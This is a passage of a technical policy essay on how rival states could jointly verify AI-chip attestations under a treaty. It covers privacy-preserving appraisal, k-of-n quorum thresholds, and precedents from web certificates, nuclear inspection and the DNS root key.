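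A treaty also has to prevent one clean chip from supplying the attestations for fifty. The method has an option for this, in which the verifiers choose a label for each round and each chip derives a pseudonym from its secret and the label. A chip always produces the same pseudonym under the same label, so the verifiers can spot duplicates within a round. Because the label changes each round, they cannot track a chip from one round to the next.

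This hides less than a host state would want, because the verifiers can still count the pseudonyms and read the firmware measurements. Hidden identities also make stolen keys harder to deal with. Sardar reports a class of "diversion" attacks that are possible when evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier. Someone who has extracted the key of any machine in the world can redirect a connection to that machine, and the party at the other end cannot tell that it has reached the wrong machine. Pseudonyms limit the harm in a treaty, because each stolen key can stand in for only one chip per round. However, the verifiers may not be able to work out whose key it was.

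The scheme takes little enough computation to run on mass-market hardware. Intel used a related scheme for years to attest the secure enclaves in its processors, then retired that service in 2025. The main obstacle is that today's GPUs don't support it. An H100's certificates identify the individual chip, so NVIDIA would have to add the feature and issue the credentials.

Another approach keeps the evidence unchanged but has all the verifiers read it on one shared machine. The states jointly inspect the machine, and each installs its own verifier software on it. The host encrypts its chips' reports so that only this machine can open them. The machine runs every state's appraisal, releases the signed verdicts and deletes the reports. The "mutually verified data center" that Harack and colleagues propose would be a suitable place for the machine.

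The machine's verdicts can carry hidden messages. Suppose a state's software rejects every chip with a certain old firmware version, even though the agreement allows that version. The state then learns from the verdicts which chips have it. With one pass or fail per chip, a fleet of 5,000 chips yields up to 5,000 bits per round. To prevent this, the states would have to read one another's code before installing it, or have the machine release only one result for the whole fleet.

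The machine also needs guards. The Ritual engineer's post describes two attacks from the autumn of 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which researchers with physical access to a server extracted the keys that Intel's attestation depends on. The equipment cost about $1,000, and TEE.fail took roughly 15 minutes. Encrypted memory is therefore not enough if one party can be alone with the machine. The post also describes a small civilian version of joint inspection called Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. Its author objects that checking every processor by hand doesn't scale, but this matters much less for a treaty, which might need only two or three such machines. The main costs would be inspectors, guards and a building that both sides can enter, and there is no working example to base an estimate on.

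Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, avoid the need for a shared building. The host would keep the chip's report and send the verifiers a proof, for example, that it holds a report that carries this round's nonce, that the report's signature leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate, that its measurements are on the approved list, and that the chip is on the enrolment list and has not already been counted. Each verifier checks the proof with its own software, without help from the others. If several firmware versions are on the approved list, the verifier doesn't learn which one the chip has.

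The duplicate check needs particular care because, if the host marked each chip with a hash of its serial number, a government with a list of serial numbers could hash them all and find the matches. The host would have to mix in a secret value, fixed at enrolment so that the host can't change it later to count a chip twice. The appraisal policy can't be secret, because the host needs to know the rules to prove that the report satisfies them. A state that wanted to keep its list of suspect firmware private would have to use the jointly inspected machine.

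Ethereum and similar blockchains measure computation in units called gas, which gives some idea of how much work checking an attestation takes. According to the same post, checking one from an Intel processor directly on such a network takes about 4 to 5 million gas, and checking one from Amazon's Nitro system takes about 63 million. A simple payment takes 21,000. Nitro uses a type of signature that these networks handle inefficiently, and NVIDIA's chips use the same type, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to the work of checking NVIDIA's attestations. But both figures are for an open check, in which everyone can see the evidence. Producing a zero-knowledge proof of the same check usually takes thousands of times more computing, while checking the proof takes a fraction of a second. The host would produce the proof, and it has plenty of computers. Someone would still need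 to measure the computing required for real GPU reports before a treaty relied on such proofs.

| | Hidden identities | Jointly inspected machine | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip answered | Hidden | Hidden outside the machine | Hidden |
| Firmware version | Visible | Hidden outside the machine | Hidden among approved versions |
| Number of chips | Visible | Hidden if it releases one result per fleet | Hidden if one proof covers the fleet |
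| Private appraisal policies | Possible | Possible, if the other states accept the code | Not possible |
| Works with current NVIDIA reports | No | Yes | Yes |

Verifiers could also use multi-party computation, in which the host splits each report into scrambled shares and the verifiers compute the verdict together without any of them seeing the whole report. According to the post, this would mean that having more verifiers again helps protect secrets, but it would add significant delay and network traffic. Each state would also need the others to take part in the computation before it could reach a verdict.

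Location is a separate problem because NVIDIA's reports don't include it. The IETF working group's agenda for March 2026 included a proposal for "privacy preserving verifiable geofencing", which suggests that some engineers want a way to prove which territory a machine is in without revealing its exact position.

Zero-knowledge proofs seem best suited to duplicate appraisal between rivals, since every state can check them independently and the host's reports never leave the country. The jointly inspected machine is easier to build with existing software and can handle private policies, so it may well come first. Hiding identities would be a poor choice on its own, because it conceals the serial numbers but leaves the fleet size and firmware visible.

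## How many verifiers must agree

Once each verifier can check a report for itself, the states have to decide how many must accept it for the chip to pass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI chips, describes a proposal for operating licences that would need approval from all or a majority of a chosen set of governments. Nobody has built a prototype. Both versions are k-of-n rules, which require at least k of the n verifiers to accept. The right k and n depend mainly on how many captured verifiers the states want the scheme to withstand.

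### Passing bad chips and blocking good ones

Suppose an interested party has captured f of the n verifiers. The captured verifiers work together, signing whatever suits that party and staying silent when that suits it better. For now, assume that the honest verifiers make no mistakes.

If a chip is bad, every honest verifier rejects it, so it can collect at most f acceptances. It fails as long as k is greater than f. If a chip is good, the captured verifiers can withhold their acceptances, which leaves n − f. It passes as long as k is no greater than n − f. A rule that protects against both kinds of abuse therefore needs

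f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

and such a k exists only if n is at least 2f + 1. It takes three verifiers to withstand one capture, five to withstand two, and seven to withstand three.

No threshold works for two rival states with one verifier each. If both verifiers must accept (k = 2), either state can block the other's chips. If one acceptance is enough (k = 1), each state can pass its own chips. The rivals therefore need at least one more verifier that both can tolerate.

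With a fourth verifier, the states can choose whether to stop two captured verifiers from passing a bad chip or from blocking a good one, but they can't do both. Under a 3-of-4 rule, a cheat needs three captured verifiers to pass a bad chip and two to block a good one. A 2-of-4 rule reverses these numbers.

The strictest policy requires every verifier to agree. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), a study of voting systems in which each member chooses whom to trust, calls such a policy "Super Safe" and notes that it lets any single member block everything.

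Verifiers can also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the unresponsive signatory among its open questions. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool count such failures separately from malicious ones in *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*. Here, if s honest verifiers might be offline in addition to the f captured ones, a good chip can rely on only n − f − s acceptances, so n has to be at least 2f + s + 1. A 3-of-5 rule can therefore tolerate one captured verifier and one power cut at the same time, while a 4-of-5 rule can tolerate only one of the two.

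### Joint verdicts that contradict each other

With 2f + 1 verifiers, the scheme is safe if acceptance is the only joint verdict, because a chip with fewer than k acceptances has no verdict. But a treaty body might also require k signed rejections before it penalises anyone. A captured verifier could then sign both an acceptance and a rejection for the same chip, and so count towards both verdicts.

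Suppose five verifiers, A to E, operate under a 3-of-5 rule, and C is captured. A and B accept a chip's report. D and E reject it because their reference values are out of date. C gives the host state a signed acceptance, then gives the rival a signed rejection. The host now has a joint acceptance from A, B and C, the rival has a joint rejection from C, D and E, and every signature is genuine.

A larger k prevents this. Any group big enough to issue a joint verdict is called a quorum. Two quorums of k verifiers fill 2k places between them, and there are only n verifiers to fill those places, so at least 2k − n verifiers must belong to both. An honest verifier signs only one verdict on each report. Two contradictory verdicts are therefore possible only if every verifier in the overlap is dishonest, and the states can rule this out by making the overlap larger than f:

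2k − n > f

Good chips must still pass when the captured verifiers refuse, so k can be at most n − f. Substituting k = n − f into the inequality gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The smallest possible n is 3f + 1, with k equal to 2f + 1. Withstanding one captured verifier now takes four verifiers instead of three, and withstanding two takes seven instead of five.

In the example, a 4-of-5 rule would have been enough. Any two groups of four share at least three verifiers, so if only C is captured, at least two honest verifiers would have had to sign both verdicts.

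Cryptocurrencies use the same numbers to avoid a different contradiction, in which somebody spends the same money twice. *Secret Quorums* (2024) describes the standard defence, which requires 2f + 1 of 3f + 1 validators to approve each payment. The quorums for two conflicting payments therefore share at least one honest validator, who won't approve both.

### Byzantine quorum systems

Malkhi and Reiter worked out the general theory in the 1990s in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*. A computer is called Byzantine if it may misbehave in any way, including by giving false answers. In their setup, n servers each store a copy of a record. One user writes a new value to a quorum of servers, and another user later reads from another quorum. The reader should get the latest value even if f servers are faulty.

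How many servers this takes depends on what the reader can check:

- If the data carries a signature, a faulty server can hide a value but can't forge one. One honest server in the overlap is enough, and n must be greater than 3f. A quorum is (n + f + 1)/2 servers, rounded up.
- If the data is unsigned, faulty servers can invent values, so the honest servers in the overlap have to outnumber them. The overlap must be at least 2f + 1, and n must be greater than 4f.
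- If readers don't know which failures the system was built to survive and just take the most common answer, n must be at least 5f.

Verifiers sign their verdicts, so the limit for signed data applies. If two verifiers are captured, signatures reduce the number of verifiers needed from nine to seven.

Malkhi and Reiter's example of signed data is a database of certificates, which is close to what verifiers would hold. They point out that a faulty server can't alter a certificate but can suppress news of its revocation. Suppose a thief extracts a chip's key, NVIDIA revokes the certificate, and the notice has reached A, B and C when the next round begins. Under 3-of-5, the stolen key still passes if C is captured, because C ignores the notice and D and E haven't seen it. Under 4-of-5, with the notice delivered to four verifiers, at most one honest verifier hasn't seen it, so the key gets at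 most two of the four acceptances it needs, one from that verifier and one from C.

*Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that protocols of this kind need at least 3f + 1 members unless at least 2f + 1 of them have a component that cannot misbehave. An example is a tamper-proof counter that never gives two statements the same number. Each verifier could in principle sign its verdicts through such a device, but each state would then have to trust a device in its rival's capital.

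Malkhi and Reiter also noticed that counting to f has a weakness, because an attacker may compromise servers together if they are under the same administration or have the same hardware and software. They therefore let the designer replace f with a list of groups of servers, where any one group might fail as a whole. For signed data, a workable rule exists as long as no three groups on the list together include every server.

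For states, the groups might be alliances. Seven verifiers might include three in one alliance, two in another, and two neutral bodies. If a whole alliance might act as one, f is 3, and the simple formula calls for ten verifiers. Seven can be enough if each alliance and each neutral body counts as one group, making four groups, and a joint verdict requires every verifier in any three of them. Any two joint verdicts then share at least two whole groups, so if only one group is captured, at least one shared group is honest. The captured group can't block a good chip either, because the other three groups are enough. The drawback is that one offline verifier stops its whole group from accepting, and two offline verifiers in different groups would prevent any joint verdict.

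### Honest mistakes

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose each of five verifiers wrongly refuses a good chip 2% of the time and wrongly accepts a bad one 1% of the time (both rates are invented). Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one verifier's error doesn't make another's more likely.

Under 5-of-5, a good chip passes only if all five verifiers accept it, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. A 4-of-5 rule also passes chips that exactly one verifier refuses, which adds 5 × 0.98⁴ × 0.02 and brings the total to 99.6%. A 3-of-5 rule also passes chips that exactly two refuse, which adds 10 × 0.98³ × 0.02² and brings the total to 99.99%. The calculation for bad chips is the same, with 1% in place of 98%.

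The table applies these rates to a fleet of 100,000 good chips. Its last three columns show how many captured verifiers each kind of abuse requires if the honest verifiers make no mistakes.

| Rule | Good chips refused per round | Chance that a bad chip passes | Captures needed to pass a bad chip | Captures needed to block a good chip | Captures needed for contradictory verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
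| One verifier | 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | about 9,600 | 1 in 10 billion | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4-of-5 | 384 | 5 in 100 million | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 26 | 2 in 1 billion | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Five verifiers that must all approve a chip would refuse almost five times as many good chips as a single verifier would. If the chips need a fresh verdict to keep running, losing 9,600 of them every round would make large training runs close to impossible, while losing eight would be a nuisance familiar to operators of large clusters from ordinary hardware faults.

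Unanimity adds little protection against honest mistakes that pass bad chips, because the chance of three such mistakes is already only 1 in 100,000. Capture is probably the bigger danger. If each verifier independently has a 5% risk of capture, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that at least three of the five are captured is about 1 in 860, more than a hundred times the chance of three honest mistakes. Under 4-of-5, the chance of enough captures to pass a bad chip falls to about 1 in 33,000, but the chance of enough captures to block good ones is 2.3%. Under 5-of-5, the chance of a block is 23%.

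Honest verifiers' mistakes also add to the harm a captured verifier can do. By the inequality, one captured verifier cannot block good chips under 4-of-5. But if it refuses every chip, all four honest verifiers must accept, and at a 2% error rate they fail to do so for about 7,800 good chips in 100,000. The same sabotage blocks about 230 under 3-of-5 and about 570 under 5-of-7. A state that wants protection against one hostile verifier in practice therefore needs more margin than the inequality requires.

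Going from 4-of-5 to 5-of-7 lowers both error rates and makes blocking harder. But the states have to find two more verifiers they all accept, and either share the evidence with them or build one of the systems that hide it.

A refused chip could submit a new report. If the mistakes are random, a second attempt under 5-of-5 cuts the refusals from 9,600 to about 920. A retry doesn't help a chip refused because of a verifier's old reference value, since that verifier will refuse it again. Retries also help cheats. Under 3-of-5, a bad chip that tries once a day for a year has about a 1 in 280 chance of being accepted at least once.

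All of these figures depend on the verifiers making errors independently. If the five verifiers share one faulty reference value, they will all make the same mistake, and changing k won't help.

### The rule for website certificates

Certificate authorities already use a similar voting rule on a huge scale. These organisations vouch for websites, so that a browser can tell a bank's real site from a fake one. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by giving the applicant a random value to put on the site and then looking for it there.

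An attacker can cheat by hijacking the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes. The certificate authority's request then goes to the attacker's server, which returns the right value. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues report in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that criminals first did this in 2022 and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. But many hijacks divert traffic from only part of the internet, so an authority that checks from several places has a good chance of noticing the hijack.

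The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, made this compulsory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) passed with the support of all 22 authorities that voted and no opposition from the browser makers. Under the current text from the CA/Browser Forum (2026), the authority checks from a primary location and from several remote ones. The primary check has to succeed, and the rules limit how many remote locations may disagree with it:

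| Remote locations used | Disagreements allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 2 |

Authorities have had to use at least four remote locations since 15 June 2026, and the minimum rises to five on 15 December. An authority with five remote locations needs four of them to agree, and the primary location must agree too.

The CA/Browser Forum also has rules to keep the checks separate. Locations must be at least 500 km apart, and the remote locations that agree must lie in at least two of the regions served by the internet's address registries. One location can't reuse another's results. An authority can retry any number of times, but agreements from an earlier attempt don't count. The regional requirement is short but still left room for doubt. Two weeks before it took effect in March, Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, was still asking the other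 members to clarify it.

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, had been doing this voluntarily since 2020. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, studied 451 million of its checks over 20 days in September 2020, when it used three remote locations and required two of them to agree. At least one remote location disagreed with a successful primary check in 1.2% of cases. Allowing one disagreement halved refusals compared with requiring all three to agree. Most refused applicants succeeded on a retry, but disagreements left 0.65% of certificates unissued at the end of the period.

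About half of the disagreements arose because the domain's own servers had not finished updating their address records, so different locations got different answers. Verifiers with reference values of different ages would disagree in much the same way, which suggests that most disputes between states' verifiers would also be innocent.

The researchers then attacked their own test domains in 62 configurations. A single location stopped 48% of the attacks. The 2-of-3 rule stopped 67%, and a 3-of-3 rule would have stopped 94%. Cimaszewski and colleagues say the two rules probably differed so much because two of the three remote locations were in the United States and the third was in Frankfurt. When only Frankfurt detected an attack, the other two outvoted it.

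Better-chosen locations improved security at least as much as requiring unanimity. In simulations, Cimaszewski and colleagues measured resilience, the share of the internet's networks from which an attacker could not obtain a false certificate for a given domain. Median resilience across domains was 88.6% under the existing 2-of-3 rule and 96.5% under 3-of-3. Adding locations in Tokyo and Singapore, with a different cloud company, raised it to 97.5% while still allowing one location to disagree.

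### What states could copy

States could copy several parts of this rule almost unchanged. The agreement could specify both the number of verifiers and how different they must be. Each verifier should obtain reference values and revocation data independently where it can, just as each location makes its own lookup.

The gradual start is also worth copying. From March to September 2025, authorities had to run the remote checks but could issue a certificate even when too many locations disagreed. Let's Encrypt had likewise begun by recording the remote results without acting on them. A treaty could begin with a similar trial, in which refusals have no consequences and the states measure how often their verifiers disagree. Figures from the trial could then replace the 2% and 1% in the example above.

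The table of allowed disagreements is flawed because adding a sixth remote location makes the check easier to pass. With five locations, four must agree. With six, two may disagree, so four are still enough, and an attacker has one more location to choose from. At a 1% error rate, a 4-of-6 rule would pass about three times as many bad chips as a 4-of-5 rule. States that admit a new verifier should therefore recalculate k from the inequalities.

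The biggest difference is that Cimaszewski and colleagues assume that the certificate authority and all its locations are honest and that the attacker interferes only with the network between them and the website. One organisation controls every location and counts the votes. The CA/Browser Forum leaves the computers that do the remote checks outside the scope of its required audits, and no state would accept that exemption for a rival's verifier. The rule's success is good evidence that voting can catch a deceived observer, but little evidence about whether it can catch a dishonest one.

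The two systems also differ in the evidence behind their votes. Each remote location observes the website separately, so adding a location may reveal something the others missed, whereas the states' verifiers all appraise the same signed report.

Finally, for a certificate authority, the allowed disagreement covers outages and slow updates, and a refused applicant can usually try again within minutes. Between states, it may also have to cover a hostile vote. A 4-of-5 rule copied from the web tolerates only one fault or hostile vote at a time, which is a good reason to prefer 5-of-7 if the states can find seven acceptable verifiers, or 3-of-5 if they can't and need joint verdicts only for acceptances.

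## Which governments and neutral bodies hold a vote

Under a 5-of-7 rule, rival states will care at least as much about who the seven verifiers are as about how many must agree. Few people have written about this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, but cover only the technical measures and not the institutions that would run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the choice of signatories as an open question. The fullest published analysis of voting among states addresses the related question of who may change the rules built into AI chips.

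### Rule changes that every major state must sign

*Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses chips that enforce an international agreement themselves. A flexHEG adds a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor checks what the chip is doing and can block computations that break the rules. For example, it might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. The rules are in the processor's firmware, so changing them requires an update.

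Aarne and Petrie call the parties that sign updates "approvers", and expect them to be major states or groups of states. Their basic design has four parts:

1. Each device receives the approvers' public keys during assembly.
2. The device accepts an update only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update has a limited lifetime, for example three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new one by then, the device locks down.
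4. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current update.

The time limit stops owners from keeping old, looser rules forever. The first updates might last only a month, so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and the current update expires on 31 March. China rejects the proposed replacement, but the other two sign an extension that keeps the old rules in force until the end of June. China has then blocked the change without stopping anybody's chips. Without the extension, all the devices would lock down, and any approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry especially that an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign anything.

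Aarne and Petrie argue for giving each approver a veto mainly because it stops any group of states from writing rules to suit itself. But vetoes may make negotiations too slow for a technology that changes this quickly, and they let the approver least worried about a risk decide how cautious everyone will be. Adding approvers makes both problems worse. However, a short list of powerful states gives smaller ones little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver.

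### The case for and against supermajorities

The alternative is a k-of-n vote, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. Aarne and Petrie think even a few large companies might have enough bargaining power to get a vote.

They object that a supermajority could act together against one state. It might slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, either over a political dispute or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a change alone. Aarne and Petrie give this number as n − k, but it is n − k + 1. Under a 5-of-7 rule, two refusals still leave five acceptances, so blocking takes three. A state that relied on their formula and settled for two votes could still be outvoted.

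They concentrate on vetoes because they expect major states to insist on enough votes to be, in effect, approvers. They still see a case for supermajorities, because the power to overrule a single state could help prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and states might agree to it if none of them knew which would end up in the minority.

Guaranteeing every state some minimum use of its chips would also limit the harm from losing a vote. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow small clusters to run, and perhaps workloads already approved as safe. But they think it would be technically very hard to build at first, and they doubt that a major state would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research even with this protection.

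### An approver that secretly signs an extension

If any one approver can sign an extension of the old rules, it can use that power to cheat. Suppose all three approvers agree on stricter rules and publicly sign the update. One of them could then secretly extend the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centres, where the chips can't detect that a newer update exists.

Requiring a majority for extensions stops any one approver from threatening the others with a shutdown by refusing to extend. With three approvers, however, any two can still threaten the third in this way.

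Attestation offers another defence. Each chip could report its firmware version, and the hardware could prevent downgrades to an older version. But a state could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit to another.

Aarne and Petrie's third suggestion is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs. The processor would not sign two conflicting updates or extensions. They leave the details to future research. As with the tamper-proof counters discussed earlier, every state would have to trust a device held by a rival.

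### Applying the analysis to appraisal

Aarne and Petrie write about updates to chip rules, so applying their analysis to the appraisal of evidence is an inference. The two problems differ in important ways. A rule update is one decision for all chips, and governments can spend weeks on it, whereas appraisal requires a decision on each of thousands of chips in every round.

The old rules can continue for another three months if approvers can't agree on new ones, but extending last month's acceptance of a chip because verifiers can't agree would defeat the purpose of asking for fresh evidence.

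The analysis applies better to the appraisal policy than to individual verdicts. The policy includes the list of acceptable firmware, which changes only occasionally and affects every chip that uses it. Changes to the policy could require signatures from all the major states, while a majority could keep the current version in force during a dispute. A k-of-n vote would then decide whether each chip complies. The signing requirement may need an exception for removing firmware with a newly discovered security flaw, because a state exploiting the flaw could otherwise veto the removal.

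The states also need a rule for changing who votes. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the same technology, Dalrymple (2025) proposes that the chips accept "a quorum to change the quorum". Control could then begin with one government or a small group and become more international without new hardware. He also wants policies that can change as often as every ten minutes in an emergency, which would be hard if rival states had to approve each change unanimously. Admitting a new verifier should be at least as hard as passing a chip. If four of seven members could admit new ones, those four could add allies until they controlled every verdict.

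### Two rival blocs and three neutral verifiers

Suppose there are seven verifiers. Two belong to states in bloc A, two to states in a rival bloc B, and three to neutral bodies. A chip passes if at least five verifiers accept it, including at least one from each bloc.

Under a plain 5-of-7 rule, 29 different groups of verifiers are large enough to pass a chip. The bloc condition disqualifies only two of these groups, each made up of one bloc and all three neutrals. It still changes the balance of power a good deal:

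| Verifiers acting together | Plain 5-of-7 | At least one acceptance from each bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers from one bloc | Can neither pass nor block a chip | Can block it |
| All three neutrals | Can block it | Can block it |
| Both blocs, without a neutral | Can block it | Can block it |
| One bloc and all three neutrals | Can pass or block it | Can block it |
| One verifier from each bloc and all three neutrals | Can pass or block it | Can pass or block it |
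| Both blocs and one neutral | Can pass or block it | Can pass or block it |

Neither bloc can get a chip approved on its own, even if every neutral body votes with it. The two blocs together can't either, because they have only four votes. But each bloc now has a veto, much like one of Aarne and Petrie's approvers. Each bloc also has a spare vote, so if one of A's verifiers is offline, the other can still satisfy the condition.

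The two votes in a bloc should belong to different governments. Aarne and Petrie expect a state with several representatives to make them vote together, so a second vote held by the same government could serve as a backup but would not add an independent judgment.

The bloc condition makes cheating harder. A's verifiers will probably accept any chip in A's own data centres, so a bad chip there would need only three more of the five required acceptances. Under the plain rule, A could get those by capturing all three neutrals, but the bloc condition requires it to win over at least one verifier in B.

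The drawback is that B can block every good chip in A. Under the plain rule, B could seriously disrupt A but not block every chip. If B's two verifiers refused a chip, all five remaining verifiers would have to accept it, as under the 5-of-5 rule. With a 2% error rate, they would fail to do so for about 9,600 of every 100,000 good chips.

When everyone is honest, the bloc condition leads to few extra refusals of good chips. At the same error rate, it raises the number of good chips refused from about 26 to 98 in 100,000, assuming that mistakes are independent.

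### Recording a violation and stopping a chip

B's veto matters much more if a chip needs a joint verdict to keep running, because B can then shut down A's data centres instead of just leaving gaps in a compliance record.

Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, but a high acceptance threshold can defeat this safeguard. A chip stops when it receives too few acceptances, so raising the number required lets fewer verifiers stop it. Under the bloc rule, which requires acceptance from five verifiers, two can stop a chip by withholding acceptance.

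Aarne and Petrie suggest reversing this for operating licences, which are signed permissions that a chip needs to keep working. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. This protects well against abuse of the off-switch, but a major state could license its own chips however they were being used.

Two thresholds would be a reasonable compromise. A chip could get a clean record if five of the same seven verifiers accepted its attestation, including one from each bloc, and permission to run if any three did. A chip that met only the lower threshold would keep running, and the dispute over its record could lead to an inspection.

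Stopping a chip would then take five refusals. If A's two verifiers always accepted A's chips, B could stop one only if all three neutral bodies also refused it. But A could keep a bad chip running if just one outside verifier accepted it. States that feared cheating more than sabotage would require more acceptances.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to let a rival know about every licence without giving it a veto. A small, known set of the host's own chips would issue the licences, and the rival would monitor all communication with those chips. The host might worry about sabotage of these chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places.

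None of this is close to a finished design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security circuits across a chip, and mentions approval by several independent parties as a possible extension. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that proposals for several jurisdictions to share the power to disable chips are still conceptual, and describes the objection to such power as mainly political.

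### Nuclear inspectors from rival countries

The seven-verifier example assumes three neutral bodies exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one candidate, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits states' nuclear activities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations to set the terms of export controls, with national agencies issuing the licences. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so only the UN version has much chance of seeming neutral to both Washington and Beijing.

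In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint nuclear inspectorate, ABACC, that is balanced between the two countries rather than neutral. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country nominates two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the twelve members of the secretariat. An Argentine and a Brazilian hold the two top posts and swap places every year.

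Each country also nominates inspectors, whom the commission appoints. They work in the nuclear industry and join ABACC only for particular missions. Each country's inspectors check the other country's facilities. Tropepi and Danese (2025), the two countries' UN ambassadors, say in *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* that this helps keep the results impartial. In 2024, ABACC had 100 inspectors on its list, called on 55 of them, and carried out 112 inspections.

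The 1991 agreement requires the two governments to fund ABACC equally. The agency's budget was about $5 million in 2015, according to ABACC (2017). Its secretary, Marzo (2025), describes it as independent of both governments. That fairly describes its legal position, but the governments still choose the commissioners and provide the money. The commission has four members, so it could split two against two.

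The IAEA provides an outside check by inspecting the same facilities, usually together with ABACC, under an agreement between Argentina, Brazil and the two agencies. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the agreement's principles include that the agencies should reach independent conclusions but avoid unnecessary duplication. The agencies share some cameras and accounting software. The arrangement is still active, and ABACC hosted a meeting of all the parties in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

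The European Union has a similar pair of inspectorates. Under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission recruits inspectors to check civil nuclear material in the member states, and pays them from the EU budget. The IAEA also inspects there, with staff paid from its own general budget. IAEA member states fund that budget, and the United States contributes about a quarter of it. A state can refuse a particular IAEA inspector. In 1992, the two agencies agreed to share equipment and, where possible, to send one person to do a job instead of two. This saves money, but on those jobs one agency has to rely on the other's inspector instead of checking for itself.

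These agencies don't combine their conclusions in a k-of-n vote, in which a conclusion counts only if a fixed number of inspectors agree. If ABACC found nothing wrong and the IAEA found missing uranium, ABACC's result would not cancel the IAEA's, and governments would have to deal with the contradiction. Nuclear inspection is therefore good evidence that rival states can accept parallel verifiers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would let a vote settle a disagreement.

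An AI agreement could copy cross-inspection by giving the host's bloc no vote on its own chips, which would leave five verifiers in the example above. If A always accepted its own chips, a 3-of-5 vote among the others would give the same results as the plain 5-of-7 rule. The change would stop the host from padding the count with its own acceptances and make the real threshold clear.

### Key holders for the internet's root zone

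The internet's root zone has a fixed threshold. The zone is the top-level directory that computers use to find domains such as .com and .org, and a master key protects it against forgery. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure devices at one site in California and another in Virginia.

Under ICANN's 2010 arrangement, each site has seven outside key holders. ICANN's staff use the master key at ceremonies, normally four times a year, and at least three of the site's seven key holders must attend each one. Each key holder has a physical key to a box containing a smart card that helps activate the device that holds the master key. Seven other people hold parts of a backup, and it takes five of them to restore it.

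ICANN chooses these people from volunteers in many countries and pays them no salary. They can't work for the organisations that manage the root zone. By the n − k + 1 formula, five of a site's seven key holders would have to stay away to block a ceremony there, while the loss of three backup parts would make the backup useless.

The ceremonies show that people from many countries can jointly control an important key for years. But the key holders have a much easier job than verifiers would. They confirm that the staff follow a public procedure, and they don't have to judge whether a powerful state is cheating. They also lack the independence that rival states would demand, because ICANN selects them, owns the devices and keeps both sites in the United States.

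In April 2020, the pandemic prevented most of the key holders from travelling. Some of them sent their keys to ICANN, whose staff used them while the key holders watched online. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so nobody would have to travel again soon. This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but it gave one organisation enough keys to hold a ceremony. Rival states would need to agree in advance on what to do when verifiers can't take part, and their plan could not involve handing keys to the host.

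## Combining separate verdicts into one signed result

Suppose five of seven verifiers have accepted a chip's report. The relying party, which might be a treaty body, a licensing office or the chip itself, needs proof that all five did so. The simplest proof is a list of five separate signatures. The verifiers could also produce a single threshold signature, which requires at least a set number, k, of key holders to take part. Or they could vote on a ledger, a shared record that many computers keep synchronized, as some blockchains already do with hardware attestations.

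These methods differ most in whether the proof shows which verifiers accepted the attestation. They also differ in the size of the proof, how easily the states can replace a verifier, and whether a chip can check the proof offline.

### Counting signatures on a list

Intel already embeds NVIDIA's signed result for a GPU in its own signed token. The two verdicts cover different components, so the relying party doesn't need to count how many verifiers accepted the same report. When several verifiers do appraise the same report, the relying party has to count their acceptances, counting each verifier only once.

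Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short algorithm for this. They wrote it for firmware updates to flexHEGs, the rule-enforcing chips from the previous section. The chip stores a table with an ID and a public key for each authorised signer. It receives the new firmware with a list of signatures, each labelled with an ID, and works through them as follows:

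1. Hash the firmware with SHA-256 and start an empty set of valid signers.
2. Take the next signature, and skip it if its ID is not in the table.
3. Skip it, too, if its ID is already in the set.
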